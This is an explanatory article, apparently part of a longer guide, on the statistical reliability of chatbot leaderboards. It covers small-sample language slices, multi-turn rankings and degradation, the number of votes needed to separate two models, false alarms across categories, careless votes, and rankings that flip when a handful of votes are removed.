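The five rankings came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge. The algorithm probably picked them because their scores were extreme and pointed in different directions, not because nearly all of Arena's voters share the tastes of one of these five groups. The results at stricter margins fit this explanation. At a margin of 0.05, a ranking covers a vote only if it gives the winner at least a 95% chance, yet seven rankings, including one from Latin prompts, still covered 95% of votes.

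Coverage also depends on choosing a ranking after seeing the vote. A Spanish speaker's vote is covered if it happens to match the Thai ranking, but nobody could have known beforehand to consult that ranking. The same problem affects a related result, in which six chosen models covered about twice as many votes as the global top six. Moondra and colleagues used whichever rankings agreed with a vote to estimate what the voter would think of models the voter never saw.

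### Fifty votes for 52 models

The language rankings are decisive for a similar reason. Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it. This makes little difference for the global ranking, which has about 1,700 decisive votes per model. But a slice may have only 50 votes, and linking 52 models in a single chain of comparisons takes at least 51.

When a model has won all its battles in a slice, the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best estimate of its strength. Raising the score always makes the recorded wins more probable, so the score grows until the software stops or a constraint limits it. The resulting score gives those wins a probability near 1. The global scores run from 867 to 1144, a spread of 277 points. A spread 100 times as wide would mean that the best model beats the worst at odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1. Human preferences are never that consistent,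 but a few unbeaten models in a small sample can easily produce such a spread.

Moondra and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In Italian creative writing, they had votes for Llama 4 Maverick over GPT-4.1 mini and for o3 over an Amazon Nova model, but no votes comparing a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitted ranking still put all four models in order.

The paper also compares the language rankings with rankings of random and hourly groups of votes, whose scores were much less spread out. This would be a useful control if the groups were as small as the language slices, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. If "hourly" means the 24 hours of the day, those groups average about 4,500 votes each. LMArena avoided this problem when it launched its expert ranking by drawing random samples with the same number of votes.

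Most languages have few battles. According to *mR3* (2025), which used the same data to train AI judges, 52% of the battles were in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. That leaves about 35,000 battles for more than 110 other languages, an average of around 300 each, or about 12 per model. Even in English, there are few votes for most pairs of models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) started from the same data and kept only decisive votes on single-turn conversations of limited length. After this filtering, only three pairs of models had met at least 100 times in English.

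Grok-4's last place in the Afro-Asiatic ranking is probably based on very few votes, because the model came out on July 9, 2025, and the data end that same month.

### Why votes cancel

Votes can cancel out even when voters don't fall into groups with conflicting tastes. Suppose 100 people compare models A and B, and each has the same 64% chance of preferring A. On average, A gets 64 votes and B gets 36. B's votes cancel 36 of A's, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel, the same share that Moondra and colleagues found. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points, an ordinary gap between two chatbots.

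Splitting the votes into small slices makes voters appear to agree more, even though their preferences haven't changed. If a slice has only one vote on a pair of models, no votes can cancel. With two votes per pair and the same 64% chance, an average of 46% of votes cancel, down from 72%.

The global ranking's modest predictions may reflect closely matched models rather than a fault in the ranking. If A wins 60% of its battles against B, the best possible prediction is a 60% chance that A wins. A 70% prediction requires a 147-point lead, and few battles were between models that far apart.

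Moondra and colleagues also make the models look closer than they are. They note that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's site in May 2026, convert this gap to a 53% win rate, and call the top 50 statistically indistinguishable. But their conversion uses powers of e, while Arena's scale uses powers of 10, which gives 57%. After 1,000 battles, a 57% win rate would have a 95% interval of about 54% to 60%, which excludes 50%. The error seems to affect only this conversion, because they report a figure of 70% for 10.3% of votes, and with powers of e even the full 277-point spread of their global ranking would give at most 67%.

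### What held-out votes would show

Preferences may still differ by language. The aggregate ranking can hide a weakness in Polish just as it can hide one in mathematics, and some languages have enough votes to reveal it. Polish and Russian together have about 23,000 battles, so chance is less likely to explain large shifts in the Slavic ranking than shifts in the Afro-Asiatic one. Moondra and colleagues also found that the global ranking covered votes in some languages better than others, and that the number of votes in a language did not explain the variation. This does not rule out chance, because chance would scatter the results for languages with few votes both up and down, without producing a trend.

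A better test would fit each language's ranking on, say, 80% of its votes and use it to predict the other 20%. If the Polish ranking predicted the remaining Polish votes better than the global ranking did, and a ranking from an equally large random sample of all votes did not, Polish voters would really have different preferences. The test should also include a ranking that starts from the global scores and adjusts them for each language only as far as the votes justify. For languages with a few hundred votes, this adjusted ranking would probably predict votes better than a separate ranking.

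Results from other extensions of the Bradley-Terry model show why it is important to test on held-out votes. Some extensions allow cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that these extensions predicted held-out Arena votes almost no better than the standard model, even though such cycles might seem plausible for chatbots with different strengths.

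### Arena's own language rankings

Arena's language rankings use votes from a much longer period and include confidence intervals. The table shows how well four of them identify the best model.

| Language | Date | Models | Total votes | Leader's score | Leader's votes | Leader's possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | December 2025 | 256 | 423,561 | 1508 ± 16 | 1,562 | 1–4 |
| German | January 2026 | 215 | 108,776 | 1507 ± 28 | 500 | 1–9 |
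| French | December 2025 | 176 | 51,497 | 1518 ± 33 | 377 | 1–23 |
| Japanese | October 2026 | 274 | – | 1542 ± 46 | 200 | 1–25 |

The Russian ranking has hundreds of thousands of votes, enough to narrow the leader's rank to a few places. In the French ranking, 23 models have intervals that allow first place. An xAI model ranked first in French and the best xAI model in Russian ranked fifth, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the languages because the models' possible ranks overlap, running from 1 to 23 in French and from 2 to 19 in Russian.

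Developers cite these ranks. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, says that its model ranked in the top seven overall and first in Chinese, French and Spanish, and presents this as a sign of multilingual ability. At the time, Arena let models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank, and three models were tied for second overall. Ranking first therefore meant only that no other model was clearly better. Languages with few votes have wide intervals, so many models can share first place.

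### Two rankings from French speakers

France has its own arena, compar:IA, which the Ministry of Culture runs with the government's digital agency. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) reported in *compar:IA* that the arena had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. That is more than four times as many French votes as Arena had in December.

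The two sites rank Mistral, a French AI company, differently. Mistral Medium 3.1 came first in compar:IA's initial ranking in November 2025, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba, according to the French school aivancity. A month later, the highest-ranked Mistral model on Arena's French ranking was 27th, though its rank could have been anywhere from 3rd to 74th.

Style may explain part of the gap. Arena's ranking used style control. In a version without it from six days later, the best Mistral model ranked fifth, with almost the same number of votes. Termignon and colleagues warn that voters on compar:IA may favor answers that are longer, sound more confident, or have more emojis.

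The voters and their questions also differ. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and in 2026 more than 1.5 million students were expected to encounter it through a national digital skills program. Science, technology and education account for 32% of prompts. Many users are reluctant to enter confidential or work-related questions because the site may publish anything they write. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that the site's publicity encourages questions about French language and culture. The way the site ran the models may also have affected the rankings, because at first proprietary models usually had a system prompt (standing instructions that steer a chatbot) and open models did not.

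Nobody can tell how much each of these differences matters, because compar:IA collects no information about users' ages, professions or locations. Both rankings come from French speakers, but neither measures ability in French alone. The site's *From votes to a leaderboard* (2026) says that compar:IA's ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not the accuracy of the answers.

### Language, voters and topics

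Arena's language slices have the same problem. The votes are anonymous, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) had to use prompt language as its only label for groups of voters. But language is a poor substitute for voters' identities. Polish had twice as many battles as Chinese in the 2025 data, although Chinese has far more speakers, so the slices depend heavily on where the site is popular. In a small slice, a few enthusiasts may cast most of the votes, and researchers can't check this because the public data do not identify voters.

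The mix of topics can also make a model look weak in a language it handles well. In the earlier example, model A beats B in 60% of coding battles and 45% of others. If these rates hold in every language, and coding makes up half of German prompts but only a fifth of Thai ones, A wins 52.5% of German battles and 48% of Thai ones. A then ranks above B in German and below B in Thai, but training A on more Thai text would not address the cause. Comparing the models on the same task in both languages would remove this effect, if there were enough votes.

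A clear difference between languages can have several possible causes. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) automatically scored Arena answers by the relevant facts they contained, then checked whether voters had preferred the answer with the better score. The votes contradicted the scores in 13% of French battles and 20% of German ones. German voters also declared the fewest ties. The models may have differed more in their ability to handle German, which would matter to a chatbot's developer, or the automatic scoring may have worked less well in German, which would be a fault in the test.

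People who build regional arenas can ask voters better questions. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for Chinese users, with its own software so that its builders could add new features. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a Basque arena where people judged the content of the answers and the quality of the Basque separately. If the two judgments conflicted, some people got a third question. A developer whose model wins on content but loses on language knows to work on its Basque, which an ordinary vote would not have revealed.

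### What a low rank in one language means

A developer whose model ranks low in Thai should first check whether the interval for that rank excludes ranks close to its overall one. If it does, Thai voters probably prefer other models for the things they ask about. This is useful to know, especially if the developer has many Thai customers, but it does not show that the model's Thai is bad. The model might write good Thai but know little about Thailand, or its answers might be too long for the people who vote.

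A high rank does not prove that a model's Thai is good either, since every model in the ranking may be poor at it. The share of "both bad" votes in each language would help show whether they are, but Moondra and colleagues left these votes out.

Benchmarks, which test models on fixed questions, can help developers find out why a model ranks low in a language. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) publishes every request and response, so developers can read the wrong answers. *Position: AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* (2026) points to existing benchmarks for Indian and African languages, such as MILU and IrokoBench, which global leaderboards leave out.

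AI judges can supply more comparisons where human votes are scarce, but their reliability depends on the language. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) used AI judges to estimate Arena scores and found that their agreement with human voters was stable across languages. Calibrating the judges separately for each language changed the average error by no more than 5 points in 10 of 13 languages. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges with human preferences in seven languages and found that some small models could barely do the task in Yoruba. Phi-4-mini, for example, gave a valid verdict only 1.9% of the time.

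The most direct check is to give the model and a competitor the same prompts in English and Thai, and have the same bilingual readers compare the answers. If the model wins in English but loses in Thai, differences in topics or voters cannot explain the result.

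## Does the length of a conversation change which model people prefer?

Some leading models rank very differently in Arena's longer conversations, and controlled tests confirm that models become less accurate over several turns. But votes alone can't show whether a model does poorly in long conversations because it handles them badly or because of which conversations become long. People decide how long to keep talking after reading the models' answers, whereas they choose a language or task before seeing any.

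### How long are rated conversations?

Most votes on Arena follow a single exchange. Arena also has a ranking for multi-turn battles, in which the user sends the same two models more than one message. In mid-November 2026, it contained at least 1.1 million battles (half the sum of the models' vote counts, since each battle involves two models), or about 12% of the 9.2 million votes in the aggregate ranking. The aggregate ranking therefore mostly reflects judgments of one answer from each model.

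Users can also continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. In the public set of votes from April to July 2025, LMArena (2025) found that around 70% were the first in their session. One session reached 118 votes. A first vote can follow several messages, and a later vote can follow just one message to a new pair, so the 70% is not the share of single-turn battles.

Some evaluations ask for longer conversations. HUMAINE, a ranking based on recruited participants, requires at least three turns and has a median of six.

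### Arena's multi-turn ranking

The table compares multi-turn scores from mid-November with the aggregate ranking that Arena published on November 18. The names in the multi-turn columns are inferred from each entry's developer, price and number of votes.

| Model | Aggregate rank | Aggregate score | Multi-turn rank | Multi-turn score | Possible multi-turn ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1526 | 1 | 1564 ± 25 | 1–3 |
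| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1521 | 2 | 1545 ± 12 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1518 | 50 | 1476 ± 22 | 9–102 |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 1511 | 3 | 1525 ± 15 | 1–11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 1507 | 11 | 1502 ± 14 | 3–41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 1504 | 4 | 1517 ± 8 | 3–12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 1502 | 30 | 1485 ± 12 | 9–75 |

The top two models are the same in both rankings, but Neon falls from third in the aggregate ranking to 50th in the multi-turn one. It trails Carbon by 8 points in the first and 88 in the second, which would raise Carbon's expected win rate against it from 51% to 62%. Neon has only 709 multi-turn votes, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the top of its interval is 41 points below the bottom of Carbon's. A large share of coding in long conversations wouldn't explain the gap either, since Neon ranked fourth in Arena's software category on November 22, again 8 points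 behind Carbon.

Anthropic has a similar question to investigate, because Fable 5.1 is 2 points behind the older Fable 5 overall but 32 behind in multi-turn battles, where their intervals don't overlap. These are the two largest drops in the table, though, and the largest drops tend to include some that chance has exaggerated. Arena publishes its past rankings by category and date, so both developers can check whether the gaps persist as votes accumulate.

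Arena also ranks models on longer queries, but a long query can come in a short conversation. For example, someone might paste in a contract, ask one question, and never send a second message.

### Users choose the length

A user who gets a poor answer may prolong the conversation by asking for a correction, or end it by voting for the other model or leaving. A good answer can also prolong or end a conversation. Because the answers affect how long a conversation lasts, multi-turn battles are not a random sample of all battles.

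This can make a model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have. Suppose model A gives the clearly better first answer in 40% of battles and model B in 20%, and users vote at once in those cases. In the other 40%, the first answers are equally good, so users send a follow-up, after which each model wins half the time. A wins two thirds of the single-turn battles, a lead of 120 rating points, but only half of the multi-turn ones. A has no lead in the longer conversations because its easiest wins ended after one turn, but a developer might wrongly conclude that A gets worse as conversations go on.

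The mix of topics affects these rankings, as it does rankings by language. If people ask more follow-up questions about programs, a model that is good at programming will do better in multi-turn battles even if it handles follow-ups no better than its rivals.

Even a fair comparison of long conversations would give the developer only one vote for several answers. Model A might get the request wrong at first and correct the mistake by the third turn, while model B starts well but later suggests a chicken dish to a user who said they were vegetarian. A vote for A doesn't show whether A's correction or B's mistake decided it. Users who leave without voting don't affect the ranking, although they may include those who were most frustrated with both models.

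### Should both models get the same messages?

In an ordinary Arena battle, both models receive every follow-up message, so neither benefits from a clearer or more patient user. But the same message has to fit two different replies, which can put a model at a disadvantage for asking a sensible question. For example, model A might ask which database the user has, while model B writes a query for MySQL. If the user replies "PostgreSQL", that answers A's question and corrects B's assumption. If the user instead writes "now sort it by date", A has to respond to a message about a query it never wrote.

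Alternatively, the user can reply to each model separately, answering A's question and correcting B's mistake as in normal use. However, the models then no longer receive the same information, and the user may explain the problem better the second time. Randomizing which conversation comes first balances this practice effect across many users, but each comparison still takes about twice as much work.

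A third option is Arena's handover, in which two new models take over the conversation after a vote. According to LMArena, both new models receive the winning answer as part of their history. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side. This produces separate votes on successive answers, and the two models being compared usually have identical histories. But the new models have to continue a conversation that other models started, and this affects the results.

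When LMArena added these later votes to first votes, the scores of all Gemini models fell, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less from the first vote to the second if the previous winner was also a Gemini model. LMArena suggested that Gemini models work better with context from their own family. But those users had just voted for a Gemini answer, so they may simply have liked Gemini's style. Arena corrects for a similar advantage in battles converted from one-model chats.

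### Controlled tests of long conversations

Researchers can avoid the problem of users choosing the length by fixing the task and varying only how the information arrives. The tests described here score answers with automatic checks or an AI judge, so they show whether models get worse but not whether the decline would change how people vote.

The best-known test is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and elementary mathematics. A problem about making snowballs, for example, became an opening question about how long the preparations would take, followed by separate messages giving the hourly output, the target and the melting rate. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. It could choose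 the next piece and its wording to suit the conversation, so conversations could differ even though the underlying information was the same.

The researchers tested 15 models, running each version of each task ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information arrived in pieces. As a control, they put all the pieces into one message as a list, and models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explained little of the loss.

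Laban and colleagues then separated what a model can do at its best from how consistently it does it:

aptitude = 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same task

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Models could often still solve the problem, but their success varied greatly from run to run. So a developer who reads one failed conversation can't tell whether the model usually fails at that point, and needs to rerun the conversation several times to find out.

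Judging from the transcripts, the models probably failed because they proposed full solutions too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong attempts. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote answers that were too long. Repeating all the user's information in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, still well below the 93% it scored with the full instruction. Setting the randomness of its output to zero helped only slightly.

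The losses differed by task and sometimes changed which model was ahead. In mathematics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5 points with full instructions but led by 6 in the multi-turn version. In Python, it trailed by 19 points with full instructions and by less than 3 in the multi-turn version. These shifts resemble the changes in LMArena's later votes, but across all six tasks the two models kept almost the same share of their original performance, 66% for Claude and 65% for Gemini.

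Real users rarely reveal exactly one fact at a time, so the size of the loss may not carry over to ordinary use. Laban and colleagues thought real losses were probably larger, because their simulated users never wandered off topic and always supplied everything the model needed. They also found that two models became unreliable even when the information was split over two turns.

### What later tests add

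Newer tests find the same problem in other settings. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports losses in all five models tested, and the models that did best with full instructions did not necessarily lose the least. A model can lose the most and still score highest, so this doesn't mean the order of the models reversed.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) shows how much the order of models can change as a conversation continues. It used medical questions and follow-ups from real patients, and an AI judge scored each answer out of 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku began 14 points ahead of GPT-4o but had dropped to about 47 by the third question, slightly below where GPT-4o had leveled off. Later questions may have been harder, which could explain some of the general decline but less easily why some models fell further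 than others. All 238 conversations reached the third question, but only 40 reached the sixth, so the later scores again depend on which patients kept asking.

During a programming conversation, a model can break code that already works. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks whose requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, something that had worked earlier broke in 40% to 73% of tasks, and later turns rarely fixed it. These failures were especially common after requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs. Developers can check for them by rerunning all the earlier tests after each such request.

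Researchers disagree about the cause of the losses. Laban and colleagues emphasized unreliability, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blamed a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found two failures in systems that look up documents before answering. Some systems got worse as soon as the question was reworded as a series of clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it as the conversation went on. At least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance.

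Developers can close much of the gap through training. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model that saw all the information at once to teach a copy of itself that received it over several turns. After this training, small models from four families reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. The training used no stronger model as a teacher, so the models already had most of the necessary ability.

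### Multi-turn coding battles

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collects human preferences through a site where users compare two programs by running them as well as reading the code. It gathered more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. Its ranking uses 4,731 votes and leaves out conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code was run. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind.

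About 76% of the conversations had two turns. The paper describes two turns as one request and one answer, but its average of 4.12 messages, or 2.06 turns, implies that each turn contains both. The site's 15 volunteer experts had to complete at least two exchanges, so the figures don't show how long people would talk without that minimum.

Zhuo and colleagues noticed that most users asked for extra features in later turns. In one example, a user asked for an event planner, tested whether its form worked, and then asked for brighter colors and more emojis. Such requests work well as shared messages because they usually make sense for both programs.

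The ranking can't show whether the extra turns changed anyone's preference, because there is no single-turn ranking from the same site to compare it with. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking was 0.68, but the two sites also differ in who uses them and whether people run the code. With at most ten models to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

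The votes seem fairly dependable. Two experienced programmers independently judged 470 of the battles and agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. BigCodeArena also let voters rate qualities such as correctness, efficiency and design. Developers can use these ratings to help explain why a program lost, but not to find the turn where it went wrong.

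### What a developer should record

To find the turn that matters, a developer needs a signal for each answer, such as a vote or a quick question about whether it helped. The system should choose at random when to ask, because people who volunteer a rating may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Arena does something similar in its converted chats, where a comparison starts at a moment the user did not choose. Arena discards the battles that users skip, but a developer should record them, because frequent skipping at a certain point may mean that users no longer see a useful difference.

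For each turn, the developer should also record the share of conversations reaching it that end there without a vote. If 300 of 1,000 conversations reach a third turn and 60 end there without a vote, the abandonment rate at that turn is 20%, not the 6% you would get by dividing by all 1,000. Some of those 60 users will have left because they had what they needed, so asking a sample of them a short follow-up question would help distinguish success from frustration.

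Users' corrections are especially useful because they often identify the mistake. The log should include the correction, the turn where the mistake first appeared, and whether the next answer fixed it. Turns that needed no correction have to count too. Arena learned this from its ranking of agents, which at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and models that were right the first time earned no credit. Since September 2026, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge.

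With this record, a developer can replay a conversation up to the turn where the mistake first appeared, run the old and new versions of the model several times each, and count how often each makes the mistake.

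## How much of a ranking is noise?

If the developer ran those replays again, the counts would change slightly, and so would a ranking if Arena collected its votes again. Chance affects the results because the number of votes is limited. Some people also vote carelessly, and the Bradley-Terry model may describe even careful votes badly. More votes reduce the errors from small samples and random carelessness, but not the errors from a model that fits badly. Small samples are usually the biggest problem for a developer studying slices. Poor fit matters most when a developer compares two versions of the same chatbot.

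### How many votes does a comparison need?

Suppose model A would win 52% of its decisive battles against model B in the long run. The number of votes needed to tell this from an even match depends on how often the developer will accept a false alarm, usually 5%, and how often the test should detect a real difference, usually 80%. With p as the true win rate, the formula is:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

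The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split takes about 4,900 decisive votes.

| True win rate | Lead in rating points | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 57% | 49 | 400 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. In the data that Jung and colleagues analyzed, 27.5% of battles ended in a tie or a "both bad" vote. At that rate, collecting 4,900 decisive votes would take about 6,800 battles.

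The table applies to direct votes between A and B, but Arena spreads its votes over more than 400 models and mostly compares any two through their results against others. Indirect comparison takes more votes because the error in A's rating adds to the error in B's. Matching the precision of 4,900 decisive direct votes would take about 9,800 decisive votes for each model, or four times as many in total, even if the opponents' ratings were known exactly.

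With 1,000 decisive votes on a model in a given slice of the data, developers can estimate its win rate to within about 3 percentage points, or 22 rating points. Arena publishes similar intervals. In one of its category rankings, the top model had 1,022 votes and an interval of ±19 rating points, and its rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 13.

Arena's interval is a little narrower than ±22 because a tie, counted as half a win, is closer to the average result than a win or a loss is. The narrower interval doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. When Arena leaves out ties, the overall leader's interval widens from ±10 to ±13, but its lead over the tenth model also grows from 29 to 36 points.

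Arena requires at least 1,000 votes to report a score. If a developer tests two codenamed variants and each gets 1,000 votes, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about ±27 points. That is as large as the gap between first and tenth place in the aggregate ranking, so one variant may score higher than the other just by chance.

These calculations treat votes as independent coin flips, but real results vary more than that. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that results between pairs of models had 1.71 times the expected variance in votes from 2023 and 2024, and 1.13 times in votes from 2025. The higher figure makes intervals 31% wider and raises the number of votes needed from 4,900 to about 8,400. Some of the excess may come from people who vote many times or from popular test questions. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a question about how many r's are in "strawberry".

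### False alarms in 53 categories

A developer looking for weaknesses makes many comparisons. Suppose a model is equally good at all 53 of Jung and colleagues' mid-level categories, and its developer tests each one at the 5% level. The developer should expect 53 × 0.05 = 2.65 false alarms, with a 93% chance of at least one. If the same were true of all 53 models in the data, testing every model in every category would produce about 140 false alarms.

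The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 53 tests, a category needs a z-score beyond 3.31 instead of 1.96, and the chance of even one false alarm stays below 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real weaknesses harder to detect. Detecting a 57% win rate takes about 870 decisive votes instead of 400.

The right z-score threshold depends on how many combinations of model and topic the analyst checked. The mathematics result for minimax-m1, with a z-score above 8, easily exceeds even the threshold of 4.29 for all 2,809 combinations of model and category. Its results on narrower topics are less clear. Jung and colleagues reported z-scores of 5.43 for algebra questions and 4.16 for advanced number theory. Both exceed 3.84, the threshold that would apply if MiniMax had searched all 400 narrow topics for its own model alone.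 Only the algebra result exceeds 4.72, the threshold for searching those topics across all 53 models.

A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags. It uses each category's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. To hold the expected share of false alarms to 10%, the developer sorts the 53 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.10 / 53, then finds the last one that falls below its limit and flags that category and all those before it. If this flags ten categories, about one is likely to be a false alarm, which is often acceptable when the next step is only to read some of the losing answers.

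Partial pooling pulls each category's result toward an average, and pulls harder when the category has few votes. Jung and colleagues smoothed their win rates with a beta-binomial model, which works like adding imaginary wins and losses to each record. In mathematics, minimax-m1 won 138 battles and lost 30, so adding 50 of each would lower its win rate from 82% to 70%. A model with 14 wins and 3 losses also starts at 82%, but it would fall to 55%, because 17 votes are weak evidence of an unusual win rate. The number of imaginary votes should depend on the data, with fewer added if results vary between categories much more than chance would explain, and more if they don't.

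Partial pooling also corrects the exaggeration that comes from singling out a model's worst category. If a model is equally good at everything and has 1,000 decisive votes in each of 53 categories, its worst category will appear, by chance, about 25 points below its overall rating on average. Partial pooling pulls that category's rating back toward the overall rating. It would also have reduced the extreme scores in language rankings fitted to as few as 50 votes.

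Pooling votes across categories can hide a real weakness in a rare kind of request. A developer who suspects such a weakness should collect new votes on that category alone. An ordinary 5% test is then enough, because the developer chose the category before seeing the new votes.

### What Arena's rank ranges mean

Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a unique rank based on its score, along with a rank spread, which is the range of ranks it could hold. The spreads are wide because the best rank assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its confidence interval and every rival's is at the bottom, while the worst rank assumes the opposite. In the mid-November table, all of the top 300 models had more than one possible rank.

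More votes for a model may barely narrow the range of ranks it could hold. The model ranked 21st had 132,181 votes and a score interval of just ±3 points, yet it could have ranked anywhere from 13th to 31st. Its developer knows its score quite precisely, but its rank remains uncertain because the 19 models in those places were within 13 points of one another.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, so it can call models tied even when the votes clearly separate them. For example, Meta's third-ranked model scored 1511 ± 6, and an Anthropic model in 11th place scored 1496 ± 3. Their rank spreads, 1 to 8 and 6 to 20, overlap even though their score intervals don't.

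Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. If each score has a 95% interval of ±5 and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is ±√(5² + 5²), or about ±7. An 8-point lead is therefore significant at the 5% level, although the two intervals overlap.

Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score, so about 21 of Arena's 427 intervals should miss. Avelar Menendez and colleagues warn that ranks derived from separate intervals can be too cautious or too confident, so their method uses adjusted intervals for the differences between models. A developer who decided in advance to compare two particular models needs only the interval for the difference between their scores. Arena's ranking code is public, so a developer who has the votes can adapt it to calculate that interval.

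### Careless votes

Developers may learn little about either answer from some votes. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that consisted only of a greeting, such as "hi there". The models' replies were often nearly the same, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% of all battles. The researchers took this as a sign of arbitrary choices, but some voters may have preferred a warmer or shorter greeting. Each model would win about half of these battles if most of the choices were arbitrary, but a model with a more popular greeting would win consistently.

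Votes on greetings make up less than 1% of the total, so they can't distort the aggregate ranking much. The greater concern is that people may vote just as casually on harder prompts, where a careful choice takes several minutes of reading.

Random votes mostly make models look more alike. If a share r of decisive votes are coin flips, a true win rate of p becomes:

observed win rate = 0.5 + (1 − r)(p − 0.5)

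If 10% of votes are coin flips, a 57% win rate becomes 56.3%, and detecting it takes about 490 votes instead of 400. If 20% are coin flips, it takes about 620. When careless voting is equally common for every pair of models, it shrinks the differences between them without favoring any model, and collecting more votes makes up for it. Careless voting can still change ranks where scores are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In the mid-November table, five places could mean a difference of as little as 1 point.

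Agreement between voters gives a rough idea of how much careless voting there could be. If each battle has one answer that most people would prefer, and voters depart from that choice independently and equally often, the agreement rates of 80% and 86% on BigCodeArena would mean that 8% to 11% of votes go against the usual preference.

But many of those votes may be careful. One programmer may want short code and another thorough comments, and whole groups of voters may differ in the same way. A developer can separate carelessness from taste by showing some voters the same two answers again later, with the sides swapped. A voter who picks the other answer the second time probably had no firm preference. This check isn't possible with Arena's public votes, because most prompts have only one vote.

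Some people may also vote dishonestly to help or hurt a particular model, so platforms need ways to detect and exclude such votes.

### Two votes that changed first place

Huang and colleagues found that removing two of the 57,477 votes in an older Arena dataset, or 0.003%, was enough to change the ranking.

Testing every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long, so the method uses an approximation. It first fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. To see whether the top-ranked chatbot could lose its place, it starts with the closest rival and estimates how much each vote affects the difference between their scores. Surprising results matter most, because the effect of a vote depends partly on how far the prediction was off. If a chatbot had a 90% chance of winning but lost, the prediction was off by 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. The method then removes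 the votes that most favor the leader over the rival and refits the model to check that the order changes. With about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

The second fit ensures that every reported change is real. But the method can miss some changes because it scores votes one at a time, and a group of votes may have a larger effect together. The true minimum may therefore be lower than the reported one.

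Removing just two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview above GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model. One user asked how to make Python classes that could be installed as a package, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B. Another asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it clearly favored those from GPT-4-0125-preview both times.

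Some lower places were just as easy to change. Changing which models were in the top three required removing 29 votes, but three were enough for the top five, and one for the top ten or the top 20. Other datasets varied widely:

| Dataset | Judges | Total votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
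| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
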